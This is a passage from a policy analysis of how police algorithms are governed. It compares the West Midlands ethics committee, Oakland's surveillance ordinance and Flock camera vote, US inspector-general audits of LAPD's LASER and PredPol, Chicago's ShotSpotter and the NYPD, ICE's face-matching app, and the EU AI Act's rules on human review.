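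The proposal also offered the usual assurance that officers would review everyone on the high-risk list, and it said that a place on the list would not by itself justify an intervention. The committee still wanted to know how the model would improve on the decisions officers already made, why its accuracy was sufficient, and what would protect young people from coercive or discriminatory interventions. Members had raised these concerns more than once, and one complained that the project was "being pushed forward no matter what". They voted unanimously to advise rejection and said that the project should end.

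The model did not go into use. West Midlands Police's *Ethics Committee Briefing Note* (2021) describes it as "paused due to the inclusion of predictive analytics", which is softer than the committee's advice. That November, in *National Data Analytics Solution* (2021), the force presented a separate violent-crime project that it said had no predictive modelling. Oswald and colleagues partly credit the committee with stopping the original model. They also write that the coding error came to light afterwards, but the police submission shows that members were told about it before they voted.

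This case is the best evidence that advice can work. The committee was sceptical of the model even when it appeared to be 54% precise, and its questions about what officers would do with the scores didn't depend on the exact figure. But the committee relies on what the force tells it, so it could not have found the error itself. If the team had missed the flaw or kept quiet about it, the committee would have kept debating whether 54% was enough.

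### How often the force followed the advice

Nobody outside the force can say whether West Midlands Police followed each of the ethics committee's recommendations. Oswald and colleagues interviewed 26 people, read the minutes of the committee's meetings and looked at two of the police lab's tools, but found no public document that systematically records this. The committee keeps a tracker, but members called it imperfect. One member thought there was a "tiny chance" that projects were going ahead without anyone telling the committee.

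The interviews give examples of how the lab responded to the committee's advice, but they don't show how often it followed that advice. After the committee objected, the lab revised the data behind a model for managing offenders, removing stop-and-searches that had found nothing. One interviewee from the lab or the police couldn't think of a recommendation they had simply ignored. But a committee member said the lab's revisions didn't necessarily fix the problems. Another police or lab interviewee complained that finished tools were sitting unused because staff were waiting for permission, which the committee has no power to give. If that is right, the committee's advice sometimes had the effect of a veto.

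Two of the researchers sat on the committee, so the success stories deserve some caution. Their criticism of its record-keeping is more convincing, because they had no obvious reason to exaggerate it.

The College of Policing's national guidance, *Governance* (2025), now tells forces to document an ethics committee's advice and "its impact on final decisions", and to publish documents where appropriate. It strongly encourages forces to use an independently chaired committee when an AI system poses a high risk to people's rights, although the chief constable still decides.

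The West Midlands committee, now called an ethics panel, also reports each year to the commissioner's governance board. Its *West Midlands Police Data, Technology and Operational Ethics Panel Annual Report 2024/25* describes a chatbot that answers non-emergency calls. After members raised concerns, the force began telling callers that they weren't talking to a person and changed the design so that they could reach one. The report contains several such successes but no full list of recommendations and responses, so readers still can't calculate how often the force took the panel's advice.

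### A committee without a commissioner

The College of Policing wants the local commissioner's office to convene and manage these committees, but the government plans to abolish police and crime commissioners. In the West Midlands, abolition would remove the office that appointed the committee's chair, provides its secretariat and publishes its papers. It would also remove one of the two officials the committee advises. Oswald had already called the committee's existence "precarious", because it has no basis in statute and depends on political support and funding.

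Abolishing the commissioner need not end the committee, because whoever takes over could keep the same members and terms of reference. In 2024 the commissioner's office was due to merge with the mayor's until the commissioner won a court case, according to the West Midlands Police Ethics Committee's *Ethics Committee Minutes and Advice* (2024). But a successor who isn't interested could let the committee lapse without repealing anything. If the force took it over instead, the chief constable would choose and support his own advisers. Making the committee a legal duty of the commissioner's successor would avoid both problems.

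A national committee is another option, but West Midlands committee members heard in 2023 that the Home Office had not received a proposal for one "enthusiastically" (West Midlands Police Data Ethics Committee, *Data Ethics Committee minutes and advice*, 2023). *Who governs the algorithm?* (Winch, 2026) still recommends the West Midlands panel as a model for the country, though Winch is a former West Midlands Police superintendent.

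### How Oakland's ordinance works

When Oakland's police want a new surveillance technology, they write an impact report on what it does, what it costs and how it could affect civil liberties, and they draft a policy for its use. The privacy commission discusses both documents in public and makes a recommendation, and the city council then votes. If the council approves the technology, the use policy becomes legally enforceable and the police must report on the technology every year. New York's disclosure law makes the police publish their policies but doesn't give the council a vote.

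The ordinance also protects whistleblowers and bars the city from signing non-disclosure agreements. This matters because vendors often keep details of their products secret, as the supplier in *Bridges* did with its training data.

The Oakland City Council's *Ordinance Amending Oakland Municipal Code Chapter 9.64* (2021) prohibits the city from using biometric surveillance or predictive policing technology, so these technologies don't get as far as an impact report. A similar ban in the West Midlands would probably have stopped the serious-violence model before anyone calculated its precision. A ban is simple to enforce and doesn't depend on a committee asking the right question, but it also prevents anyone from finding out whether a particular model would have helped.

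When the ordinance passed, the ACLU of Northern California's *Oakland Becomes Latest Municipality to Reclaim Local Control Over Surveillance Technologies* described it as requiring "review and approval" by both the commission and the council. In practice the council alone decides, as a 2025 dispute over licence-plate cameras showed.

### The dispute over Flock cameras

Flock Safety makes cameras that record the number plates and backs of passing vehicles. Oakland already had about 300, which the California Highway Patrol managed, according to KTVU's *Oakland committee votes down expansion of Flock cameras amid heated debate*. The police wanted the city to run the cameras itself under a two-year contract worth about $2 million. They also wanted to install up to 40 more and connect privately owned cameras to the system.

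Connecting private cameras required a new use policy. In October the commission voted 4–2 to recommend that the council reject it, as Briefly's *Oakland privacy commission doesn't want Flock surveillance system expanded* reports. Commissioners worried about who would get the data and whether Flock could be trusted, according to Davis Vanguard's *Oakland Committee Rejects $2.25M Surveillance Contract with Flock Safety* (2025). Police in other states had reportedly used Flock cameras for immigration-related searches, and Oakland, as a sanctuary city, limits its cooperation with federal immigration enforcement.

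Briefly's *Oakland rejects $2 million contract with surveillance company* reports that two commissioners resigned in November and one of them sued the police department. On 18 November, four council members considered the contract in the Public Safety Committee, where about 200 people had signed up to speak. The vote was 2–2, with Carroll Fife and Rowena Brown against, so the contract did not advance.

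The setback lasted about a month. The council's Rules Committee fast-tracked the contract to the full council, which approved it 7–1 in December after a four-hour discussion. Only Fife voted no, according to Hoodline's *Oakland City Council Approves $2M Contract with Flock Safety Amid Privacy Concerns* (2025). Since the council has eight members, Brown must have changed sides.

By then the contract had new conditions, listed in Particle News' *Oakland Council Approves Two-Year Flock Deal to Expand License Plate Camera Network*. The police may not share data with immigration authorities, or for other states' investigations into reproductive or gender-related care. New data-sharing arrangements need approval from two sides. The contract also requires independent audits every quarter, and the city must invite bids from other vendors within 18 months.

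The commission lost the vote, but these conditions address both of its main objections. It deserves only part of the credit, since pressure in the same direction also came from residents, council members and a lawsuit. Because the commission refused early, the council knew its specific objections before deciding and had to overrule them in public.

### Whether advisers or politicians should decide

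The case for advisory review is strongest early in a project. West Midlands data scientists can bring the committee a half-formed idea and drop it without embarrassment. By the time a city council sees a proposal, it usually has a price and a vendor, and the police have already argued for it, which makes it harder for them to back down. Expert advisers can also ask how a model handles missing data, which few politicians would think to do.

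Advisers may get franker answers in private, but the West Midlands experience suggests that this advantage is easy to exaggerate, because the project team admitted its coding error in a paper that was later published. Staff could speak freely in a meeting even if the figures, the advice and the chief constable's response were published.

A public vote is better for deciding whether the benefits justify the intrusion. Two people can agree on how many stolen cars the Flock cameras would find and still disagree about whether police should record everyone's movements. Voters can remove a council member whose decision they dislike, but not a chief constable. The council can also refuse to pay, while the West Midlands committee can only advise the force. Ben Green has argued for democratic approval of government algorithms for similar reasons.

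But politicians can vote on a tool without noticing that a claim about it is false. If the serious-violence team had taken its 54% figure to a city council, the members might have debated privacy without realising that the figure was wrong. The two procedures would work better together, with experts testing the claims first and elected politicians then deciding in public whether to accept the remaining risks.

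### What approval can't settle

Even a careful review before purchase can't show how a system will perform two years later or what officers will do with it. The West Midlands committee reviewed a model for managing offenders, which forecasts who will commit high-harm crime within two years, before the force trialled it. When the lab measured the model's performance between September 2021 and April 2022, accuracy was 92% but precision was only 38%.

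These figures are compatible because few offenders went on to commit high-harm crimes. The lab's other measurements imply that about 5% did, so a useless model that flagged nobody would have been about 95% accurate. Precision had also fallen since the first tests. The lab presented its evaluation to the committee in November 2022, but Oswald and colleagues found no comment in the minutes on the fall in precision. The evaluation also showed that offender managers weren't using the forecasts much. So reporting back is not enough if nobody has the job of checking the figures and following them up.

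A model's design can also change after review. The lab originally excluded people who were only suspects from this model, but later proposed including them. In June 2024 some committee members were still worried that this would put many more people on the high-risk list.

The force has no general duty to return a system to the committee once it is in use. Police staff also change jobs often, so the officer who heard the committee's concerns may have moved to another job by then. In 2024–25 the committee reviewed a model that predicts which stalkers will go on to commit serious crimes. It was worried about false positives and false negatives, and asked to see the project again after further development. In December 2025 West Midlands Police listed a stalking model among four predictive models in use, but did not say whether it had gone back to the committee first.

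Some projects do return to the committee. West Midlands Police's *Evaluation of 4 week predictive tools* (2023) reports that, in testing, the knife-crime forecasts had an average error 18% lower than the traditional hotspot method. That partly answers the committee's question about whether the model adds anything, but it doesn't address the other worry about how officers would treat people in the places the model picked out.

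Oakland's yearly reports are an improvement, because the police have to return for review without being asked. But the police write the reports. At one review in April 2026, commissioners discussed how often officers used a surveillance tool and who authorised its use. The police agreed to add a statement that they had identified no violations of the city's policy, and the commission recommended the report to the council, according to the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *June 4 PAC Agenda Packet* (2026). The statement may well be true, but someone outside the department would have to examine the logs to confirm it. The former commissioner's lawsuit over Flock alleges that the police broke their own data-sharing rules, the kind of violation such an examination should find.

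Neither procedure requires anyone to measure how many wrong outputs officers catch. A committee or council could make that measurement a condition of approval, and let the approval expire unless an outside auditor has tested officers' checks and published the results. Oakland's two-year contract already gives the council another chance to refuse the Flock cameras, although by then the police will be more used to having them.

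## Audit after use by American inspectors general

In Oakland, the police write the yearly reports on their own surveillance tools. Los Angeles, Chicago and New York each have an inspector general who can examine the records behind such reports. An inspector general works for the government but outside the reviewed department's chain of command. The office can usually demand documents and data and publish its findings, but it usually can't order the department to change. Campus Safety's *Accuracy of ShotSpotter Gunshot Detection in Question* (2021) notes that Chicago's inspector general has subpoena power.

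A police department's internal auditors may see the same records, but they work for the department. California's RIPA Board, which studies police profiling, is considering internal audits for places where outside auditing capacity "may be limited or absent", according to its *Accountability Research Outline*.

The three cities place their inspectors general in different parts of government. The Los Angeles inspector general works for the Police Commission, a panel of five civilians that oversees the police department. Chicago has one inspector general for the whole city government, with a section for public safety. New York's police inspector general works in the city's Department of Investigation, whose commissioner fills the post.

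### The "chronic offenders" of Los Angeles

Campaigners prompted the Los Angeles audit. In May 2018 the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition criticised the department's predictive policing and asked the inspector general to review it, according to MuckRock's *Eight years in, LAPD can't measure PredPol's effect on crime*. The Los Angeles Police Commission held a public meeting in July and ordered a review in August. Its inspector general, Mark Smith, published the *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* in March 2019.

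One of the programmes, Operation LASER, began in 2011 and had spread to 16 of the city's 21 police areas. In the part that ranked people, analysts searched arrest reports and officers' notes of street encounters for anyone connected with violence or guns, and gave those people points. Under the 2017 rules, a person got five points each for being in a gang, being on parole or probation, every recent arrest for a violent crime and every recent incident involving a gun. Every "quality police contact" added one point, although none of the documents the police gave Smith defined the term.

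Each area was supposed to list the 12 people with the most points, and its commander had to approve the list. Officers could then send a listed person a letter, knock on their door or check for outstanding warrants. Officers could also receive a bulletin with the person's photograph, address and arrest history.

Smith's staff examined the programme's database, the bulletins and the data on police patrols, and visited eight areas. They found that officers in five areas had chosen people through informal suggestions from colleagues. Officers in three areas said they calculated points for such people anyway, so they could enter them in the database. Officers in two areas did not use the points.

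The site visits showed that in some cases officers had chosen the person before anyone calculated a score, which is the opposite of automation bias. The data could not show this, and an auditor who only compared the scores with the final list might have thought that officers were agreeing with the system.

The database held 637 people, and 112 of them had no points. Only 255 had points broken down by category. Of those, 44% had at most one arrest for a violent crime and about half had none for a gun crime, although the programme was meant for the most violent repeat offenders. Staff had not recorded when each person joined or left the active list, so nobody could work out how long people had been on it. The department supplied no bulletin for 42 of the 101 people Smith's office selected for closer review.

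The written guidance also told officers that they could stop a listed person, then added that "in many situations" stops should be "constitutional and legal". The Los Angeles inspector general asked the department to say that this applied in every situation.

The list may have affected fewer people than campaigners feared, but the evidence for this is weak. Almost 30% of those in the database had no recorded updates, and when officers looked for someone on the list, they failed to find them about 70% of the time. But about half of the recorded updates were arrests or stops, and in most cases Smith's staff couldn't tell whether the programme had led to them.

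CBS News reports that Latinos and African Americans made up 84% of the active list. Smith did not call this overrepresentation, because the two groups' share of arrests for violent crime was similar. That comparison helps check whether officers chose people in proportion to arrests, but not whether the police had made those arrests fairly.

### Patrol hours from parked cars

Two other tools predicted where crime would happen. LASER also drew zones around clusters of gun crime. PredPol, a commercial program, marked small boxes on a map where it expected car thefts and break-ins in the next 12 hours. Officers with no calls to answer were supposed to spend time in these places to be seen.

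To find out whether this worked, the department needed to know how long officers had spent in the LASER zones. Its data showed 138,498 hours in 2018, but 51% came from cars that were not in service. The department argued that even an empty police car deters crime. However, three zones contained police buildings, and the system counted cars parked at those buildings as patrols. The inspector general calculated that these cars may have accounted for up to a third of all the hours.

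The PredPol figures were no better. The department had two systems for measuring the time officers spent in the boxes. One recorded 3,877 hours for the Devonshire area over a year, and the other recorded 901. For the Harbor area, the first recorded 9 hours and the second 373. In January 2019, about 74% of visits to the boxes lasted less than a minute, so most were probably officers driving past. The box with the most visits, 458 in a month, contained a police building.

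Smith therefore could not say whether either tool reduced crime. Violent crime fell by 5% inside the LASER zones between 2017 and 2018, and by 4% outside them. The zones did better than their surroundings in seven police areas and the same or worse in six.

Earlier evaluations had been more favourable. Justice & Security Strategies, a consultancy, reported that LASER had cut homicides in one police area from 36 to 16 in a year. But the consultancy had helped design the programme and received about $413,000 of the $900,000 spent on it. Homicides in a single area can also change a lot from one year to the next.

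The evidence for PredPol was better. In a controlled trial, patrols guided by the program reduced expected crime by 7.4%, twice as much as patrols guided by human analysts. Founders of the company co-wrote the study, which is a reason to repeat the experiment but not to dismiss it. Smith's audit does not contradict the result, because the program might have picked good locations while the department failed to record what its officers did there.

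### What ended each programme

The department had suspended the list of offenders in August 2018, after the commission's public meeting and seven months before Smith published his audit. It was working on a narrower version with an appeals process. After the audit, Chief Michel Moore dropped that version and told the commission that he would end the programme, according to Government Technology's *LAPD to Halt Some Data Programs After Critical Audit*. The Los Angeles Times' *LAPD ends another data-driven crime program touted to target violent offenders* (2019) reports that the department scrapped the rest of LASER in April 2019, a day after commissioners questioned whether data-driven strategies worked.

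The department kept using PredPol for another year. Moore argued that police needed location-based strategies, and seven months after the audit he announced that he would change the program rather than end it, according to Government Technology. In April 2020 he ended it, effective immediately. BuzzFeed News quotes a memo in which he blamed the city's financial crisis during the pandemic, not the objections of activists. His explanation is slightly odd, because Smith had found that the department was getting the software free in 2019. The department may have started paying since then, and it also had the cost of tracking the patrols.

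The audit probably made it much harder to revive the list of offenders. It had less effect on PredPol, which the police kept using even though they could not show that it worked.

### Chicago's risk scores and gunshot alerts

Chicago's inspector general had examined a similar list. In a 2020 advisory, the office reviewed models that the police had used to estimate people's risk of shooting someone or being shot. It questioned the reliability of the scores, the training of the officers who used them and the controls on who could see them. It was also concerned that arrests could count against people who had not been convicted. The police had already stopped using the models, so the advice was mainly useful as a warning to anyone who wanted to build another.

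The office's 2021 report on ShotSpotter examined a system that was still in use. After a vendor employee listens to a recording and confirms a gunshot, a police analyst in a district support centre contacts the city's emergency dispatchers, who send officers. Some officers also get the alert directly on their phones.

*The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021), by the Chicago Office of Inspector General, covers the 50,176 alerts that passed this human check and led to a police response between January 2020 and May 2021. The office used dispatch records to find out what officers reported afterwards.

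| Recorded outcome | Alerts | Share of all alerts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probable gun crime | 4,556 | 9.1% |
| Other crime | 948 | 1.9% |
| No crime | 36,326 | 72.4% |
| No outcome recorded | 8,346 | 16.6% |

The 4,556 gun crimes are 9.1% of all alerts but 10.9% of the 41,830 with a recorded outcome. The office's own summary confuses the two percentages, and so does *Chicago Inspector General Police Use ShotSpotter Justify Illegal Stop and Frisks* (2021), by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. The missing outcomes matter more. But even if all of them had been gun crimes, which is very unlikely, officers would have recorded a gun crime after only about 26% of alerts.

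### Why 9% is not an accuracy rate

The vendor, now called SoundThinking, objects in *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* that the office examined how police used the tool, not how well it worked, and that the data were incomplete. Both points are correct. An alert can be accurate even if police find no evidence of a crime. For example, someone may fire into the air and leave before officers arrive, and the officers may not find the bullet casing in the dark.

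The inspector general's office examined what the police got from the alerts in return for their time and the city's money. Deborah Witzburg, then the deputy inspector general for public safety, said of the report, "It's not about technological accuracy."

But the company's own figure of 97% accuracy doesn't establish how often its alerts are right either, because it depends on police departments telling the company about its mistakes. If officers find nothing and don't complain, the company counts the alert as correct. The audit treats the same alert in the opposite way. Officers found nothing after thousands of alerts, and nobody knows how many of those were gunshots and how many were fireworks.

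The audit also can't show how well the vendor's employees check the recordings, because it covers only the alerts they confirmed. It doesn't measure how often they override the algorithm or how often they catch its errors. The police could measure both by firing blanks and setting off fireworks without warning the vendor, and recording the time and place of each.

Even perfectly accurate alerts would not show that the system is worthwhile. The office cites a study of Washington, where residents called the emergency number about only 12.4% of gunfire incidents, so microphones can alert police to many shots that nobody reports. This is the best argument for the system, especially if an officer reaches a wounded person sooner. But the office also cites a study of St. Louis, where police responses to reported gunfire rose by 80% after the microphones were installed, with no significant reduction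 in crime. A third study, of 68 large metropolitan counties, found no significant effect on gun homicides or arrests.

### Stops that no single alert explains

In the Chicago audit, the office checked what officers did with the alerts by matching dispatch records with the reports that officers must file when they stop someone. It found at least one stop for 1,056 alerts, or 2.1%, involving 1,740 people. Officers patted someone down after 825 of these alerts and recovered a gun after 152.

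These numbers may be too low, because officers didn't always file a stop under the alert's number. The office therefore searched the written descriptions of stops for mentions of ShotSpotter and found 1,366 more reports. It read 72 of them, of which 13 referred to a particular alert. In another 10, officers said there were often alerts in the area and gave this as part of their reason for stopping someone or for how they handled the stop.

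In one case, a man crossing the street made a rude gesture at officers and shouted at them. They noticed something heavy in his hoodie pocket and, because of the many alerts and gang activity nearby, decided it might be a gun. They stopped him and patted him down but found no weapon. In the only one of the ten cases where the office could identify an arrest, officers chased and arrested a man carrying a loaded pistol.

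If the 72 reports were typical, officers relied on the general frequency of alerts in about 190 of the 1,366 stops. The sample is small, so the true number could easily be half or one and a half times that. But even a few such cases show a gap in the human check, which an auditor who tested only the vendor's employees would miss. Those employees decide whether a noise was a gunshot, but nobody reviews whether a neighbourhood's record of alerts, including the false ones, is a good reason to search a person who lives there.

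### The contract outlasts the audit

Chicago signed a three-year, $33 million contract with the company in August 2018. The police asked for an extension in November 2020, and the city granted two more years that December, eight months before the inspector general's report. An audit before the extension could have influenced the city's decision.

The office concluded that the available data did not clearly show the system's value, and that poor police records might make a well-informed decision impossible. It made no recommendations, and the city kept the system. Babwin (2021), in *Chicago watchdog harshly criticizes ShotSpotter system*, calls the report "scathing", but a reader could also take it as a request for better data.

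A new mayor, Brandon Johnson, ended the city's use of the microphones in 2024, as he had promised in his campaign. The police superintendent and most of the city council wanted to keep them. The audit gave Johnson evidence for his decision, but it did not convince people who thought that even a small chance of reaching a shooting victim was worth the cost.

### New York audits what the police disclose

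In New York, the Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act of 2020 requires the police to publish policies on the use and impact of their surveillance technologies. The New York City Department of Investigation's report *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the NYPD Issues Report* explains that the act also directs the inspector general to audit every year whether the police follow these policies. The audits therefore give the council a series of findings on the same subject, which Los Angeles and Chicago did not have.

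The first report, the New York City Department of Investigation's *An Assessment of NYPD's Response to the POST Act*, came out in November 2022. The inspector general accepted that the police had largely met the letter of the law, but found their policies too general. The police had also grouped several technologies under a single policy. This makes an audit difficult, because a policy that covers a whole group of tools may be too vague for the use of any one tool to violate it.

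The office issued two more reports under the Act in 2024, in May and December. The December report, on drones, found that the police had violated their own disclosure policy (Pozarycki, 2024, *NYPD's eye-in-the-sky drone program violated its own public disclosure policy*). The Legal Aid Society, which represents New Yorkers who can't afford a lawyer, had asked the inspector general to investigate the rollout of new police technology. In *NYPD Violated Surveillance Technology Rules*, the society welcomed a report confirming that the city had broken the law.

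The police accepted 21 of the 24 recommendations that the inspector general made in 2024 on all subjects, according to the New York City Department of Investigation. But the opening speaker at a council hearing in February 2025 complained that the police were still grouping technologies and had not addressed recommendations on internal oversight, public disclosure and unequal effects on communities, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Recent reports and ongoing challenges in NYPD's compliance with the POST Act* (2025). Both accounts can be true, because the 21 acceptances cover only one year's recommendations, and accepting a recommendation takes less time than carrying it out.

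The council then amended the law to require the police to publish a separate policy for each technology, which the inspector general could previously only recommend. The police also have to give the Department of Investigation a list of the technologies they use. Without such a list, an auditor can check the published policies but may not notice that one is missing.

These stronger duties came just as the office lost its inspector general, Jeanene Barrett, who left on 19 December 2025. An acting inspector general, Christina Soto, and an acting investigations commissioner issued the New York City Department of Investigation's *2026 OIG-NYPD Twelfth Annual Report* (2026) the following April. The office also had vacancies for investigators. Even with those filled, it would have about one investigator for every 2,400 police officers, according to Hoodline (2026).

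Sussman (2026) reports in *Mayor Mamdani Is Not Doing Enough on NYPD Oversight* that in May 2026 the department said it felt it had to wait for a permanent commissioner before appointing a new inspector general. A spokesman for Mayor Zohran Mamdani said the mayor had never made a campaign promise about the office. There may be good reasons to let a new commissioner choose, but an acting inspector general who wants the permanent job has a reason to avoid annoying the people who will fill it.

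Even full compliance with the disclosure law wouldn't show how well officers check face matches, because the law covers what the police publish.

### Face matches by immigration agents

Fewer people are left to do this work at the federal level. Agents of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of the Department of Homeland Security, use a phone app called Mobile Fortify. An agent photographs someone's face, and the app searches government databases and displays a possible identity and information about the person's immigration status. The department says the app is a lawful way to identify people. The agent deciding whether to detain someone also checks the match, whereas in the London trials an operator in a control room compared the pictures.

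It is unclear how much ICE expects agents to check the app's matches. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, said in 2025 that ICE officials had described a match as a "definitive" determination of a person's status. He said an agent could ignore a birth certificate showing that the person was American. If agents follow that rule, the human check is nominal by design, because they can disregard the best evidence that the app is wrong.

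Several offices within the department could investigate. Its privacy office reviews new systems, its Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties looks into complaints, and its inspector general can audit both the app and the agents. In 2025 the department cut most of the staff of the civil rights office and of two offices that handled complaints about immigration services and detention. It said these offices had obstructed immigration enforcement by adding bureaucratic hurdles.

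Advocacy groups sued, arguing that the department could not shut down offices that Congress had created. The government replied that it would keep performing the duties required by law. A small staff may be able to receive complaints and publish a yearly report, but it is unlikely to be able to reconstruct thousands of street encounters and find out what each agent saw on the phone.

President Trump also dismissed more than a dozen federal inspectors general early in 2025, citing changing priorities. He kept Joseph Cuffari, the inspector general for Homeland Security and the official best placed to audit Mobile Fortify. The dismissals may still have made Cuffari and his colleagues more careful about whom they criticise, though this is hard to prove. In 2026 Cuffari's office began an audit of how the department collects, shares and secures biometric data. The audit could reveal whether ICE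 keeps pictures it should delete, but it won't establish how many wrong matches agents accept unless the auditors also examine individual encounters.

Illinois and Chicago have challenged such scans in court, as part of a wider case about immigration enforcement in the state. The court may decide whether agents can scan people without consent. As in the British cases, it can do so without finding out how often agents act on a wrong match.

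### What gave the audits effect

The Los Angeles findings depended on access to data. Policy documents would not have shown an outsider that the department was counting cars parked at police buildings as patrols. But inspectors can only use the records that exist. Chicago's inspectors had the dispatch database and still couldn't determine what had happened after the alert in one in six cases. None of the three city offices measured how many wrong outputs the human reviewers caught, which would have required planted test cases as well as records.

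Published audits had the most effect where someone with power was ready to act on them. In Los Angeles, civilian commissioners questioned the programmes in public within a month of the audit, and LASER ended the next day. New York's inspector general criticised the grouping of technologies for years, and the council eventually made separate policies compulsory. In Chicago, the mayor ended the contract even though most of the council opposed doing so. Without a willing politician or a compulsory vote like Oakland's, change may require a lawsuit, as it did in Detroit, where a settlement restricted arrests based on face matches.

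The federal dismissals are a better test of protection from removal than the cities, where none of these audits led a mayor to dismiss an inspector general. The law requires the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing an inspector general, and Trump gave neither. In September 2025 a federal judge, Ana Reyes, ruled that he had broken the law. She did not reinstate the dismissed officials, partly because he could have sent the notice and removed them again a month later. The rule gives Congress time to object, but it doesn't prevent a removal if Congress stays silent.

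## European Union law on human review and outside supervision of police systems

American inspectors general get their powers from separate city and federal laws, so some are much better protected than others. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets common rules for 27 countries. It covers the people who review a system's outputs and the authority that supervises the police. Most of these rules don't apply yet, so nobody knows yet how well they work.

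The Act separates providers, who develop a system, from deployers, who use it. A police force that buys software is a deployer, and one that builds its own is both. The strictest rules short of a ban apply to "high-risk" uses, which the Act lists in an annex. The list includes remote biometric identification (the Act's term for live and retrospective facial recognition and similar methods) and tools that estimate a person's risk of committing or suffering a crime. Gunshot detection and PredPol's crime maps would probably not be on the list, because the police entries concern people and evidence rather than places.

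| | Live identification | Retrospective identification | Personal risk score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outside permission | For each use | For some searches | No |
| Two people confirm the result | Yes, with an exception | Yes, with an exception | No |
| Who tests the system first | The supervisor, or sometimes the provider | The supervisor, or sometimes the provider | The provider |
| When the rules apply | Permission since February 2025, the rest from December 2027 | December 2027 | December 2027 |

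The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force a week earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). In the preamble to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the legislators attribute the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national supervision. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* reports that 13 member states had not announced their authorities a week before the 2025 deadline. Systems already in use may have even longer, because the Act as adopted in 2024 gave public authorities until August 2030 to make them comply.

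### What operators must be able to do

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Operators must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and "remain aware" of automation bias. *Article 26* requires a police force that deploys such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

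These rules cover most of what an effective human check needs, including information, skill and authority, and "support" could include enough time. They do not address the operators' motives. A force could give its operators good training and a stop button, then reward them for getting through as many alerts as possible. The Act also sets no minimum share of errors that operators must catch, so a force could meet these conditions while its operators missed most of the wrong matches.

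It's unclear whether VioGén would have to follow these rules. The Act's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people. VioGén adds up fixed weights, but its developers used statistics from past cases, so lawyers could argue either way. If the rules do apply, Article 14 requires that operators can "disregard, override or reverse" an output, but Spanish officers may only raise a VioGén risk level.

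### Two people for each match

For remote biometric identification, Article 14 also bars anyone from acting on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The Act's preamble (artificialintelligenceact.eu) adds that one of them may be the person operating the system, and that automatic logs may be enough to record both checks.

How much the second person helps depends on what "separately" means in practice. Suppose the system produces 100 wrong matches and the first reviewer catches 40. If the second reviewer is equally good and judges independently, she catches 40% of the remaining 60, which brings the total to 64. If she accepts her colleague's answers, the total stays at 40. In both cases the log contains two confirmations for every match that police act on. Article 14 doesn't require the first reviewer's answer to be hidden from the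 second.

Even 64 is optimistic, because pairs of faces that fool one person, such as brothers, tend to fool another. A second check also rejects some correct matches. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of them, the two together reject almost 10%. A second check may still be worthwhile, and Johann Laux also favours collective decisions in his design principles for oversight.

But the rule doesn't apply to law enforcement or border control where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. There is a reasonable argument for this exception in an emergency, because a kidnapper may leave the station while a second officer studies the pictures. The argument is much weaker for a stored image from last week's burglary. Article 14 doesn't limit the exception to emergencies, or require a government to measure how many errors second reviewers catch before it drops the second review.

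### Permission from outside the force

The Act bans police from using live identification in public places, with three exceptions. Article 5, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, allows it where strictly necessary to find certain victims or missing people, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in serious crimes. National law must also permit it. The force must assess the effect on people's rights and get permission from a court or an independent administrative authority. In an urgent case, it can start without permission but must request it within 24 hours. The Met's procedure would not meet the requirement for independent permission, because its own senior officers authorise deployments.

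The rules on retrospective identification are looser. When police search for a particular suspect or convicted person, they must ask for permission beforehand or within 48 hours. Permission can come from a court or from an administrative authority whose decision is binding and open to challenge in court. Article 26 doesn't require this authority to be independent. If the court or authority refuses, police must stop the search and delete the data.

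Police need no permission for the "initial identification" of a potential suspect from objective facts linked to the offence. This exception probably covers a large share of ordinary searches, such as an attempt to identify a burglar from a doorbell camera. A stranger who resembles the burglar is also most at risk of being misidentified in these searches. Police need permission mainly when they already have someone in mind and want to find where else his face appears, so the requirement is better at limiting surveillance than at preventing mistaken identity.

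Article 26 deals with mistakes by forbidding police to base a decision with an adverse legal effect "solely" on a retrospective match. Police could avoid this ban by having an officer nominally check the match, unless courts read "solely" strictly.

The force must record each retrospective use in the police file and report yearly to the supervisor. The reports can combine several deployments and leave out sensitive operational data. Forces must normally keep automatic logs for at least six months, so an auditor who visits once a year could find that half the year's logs have been deleted.

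### Who tests the system before police use it

Article 43 of the Act governs testing before use. A provider of a biometric system who fully applies official technical standards can either assess the system itself or have an outsider assess it. If there are no such standards, or the provider doesn't fully apply them, an outsider must assess the system. The outsider is a certification company for most products, but for police systems it is the public authority that will later supervise their use.

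That prevents a company paid by the vendor from testing police systems, but the authority may later have to investigate a system that it approved. The authority could reduce this problem by using different staff for approvals and investigations. Outside testing may also decrease once official standards arrive, since providers who follow them can then assess themselves.

Under the Act, the provider of a police risk score always does its own assessment. If West Midlands Police were in the EU, its data scientists could have signed off their own serious-violence model. They found and reported the flaw in their code, so self-assessment has some value. The developers also know the model and have the data, and few outsiders may be able to do the job. But the Act requires outside testing only where errors are easier to establish. A forecast of violence is much harder to disprove than a face match,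 which a fingerprint can show to be wrong.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned police from using AI to predict that someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective facts linked to criminal activity. A force could therefore avoid the ban by describing a nominal check as a human assessment. An auditor would have to find out whether officers had those facts before they saw the system's score.

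Biometric Update's *All eyes on AI Act exemptions* describes another exception. In exceptional situations, for example on grounds of public security, the supervisor can let police use a system before the assessment is complete. The provider must finish it afterwards.

### A register that the public can't read

Providers and public bodies must register high-risk systems in an EU database. Police entries go into a secure section that only the European Commission and the national supervisors can read. Under the 2024 text, these entries omit the summaries of the force's impact assessments and the description of the system's data and logic.

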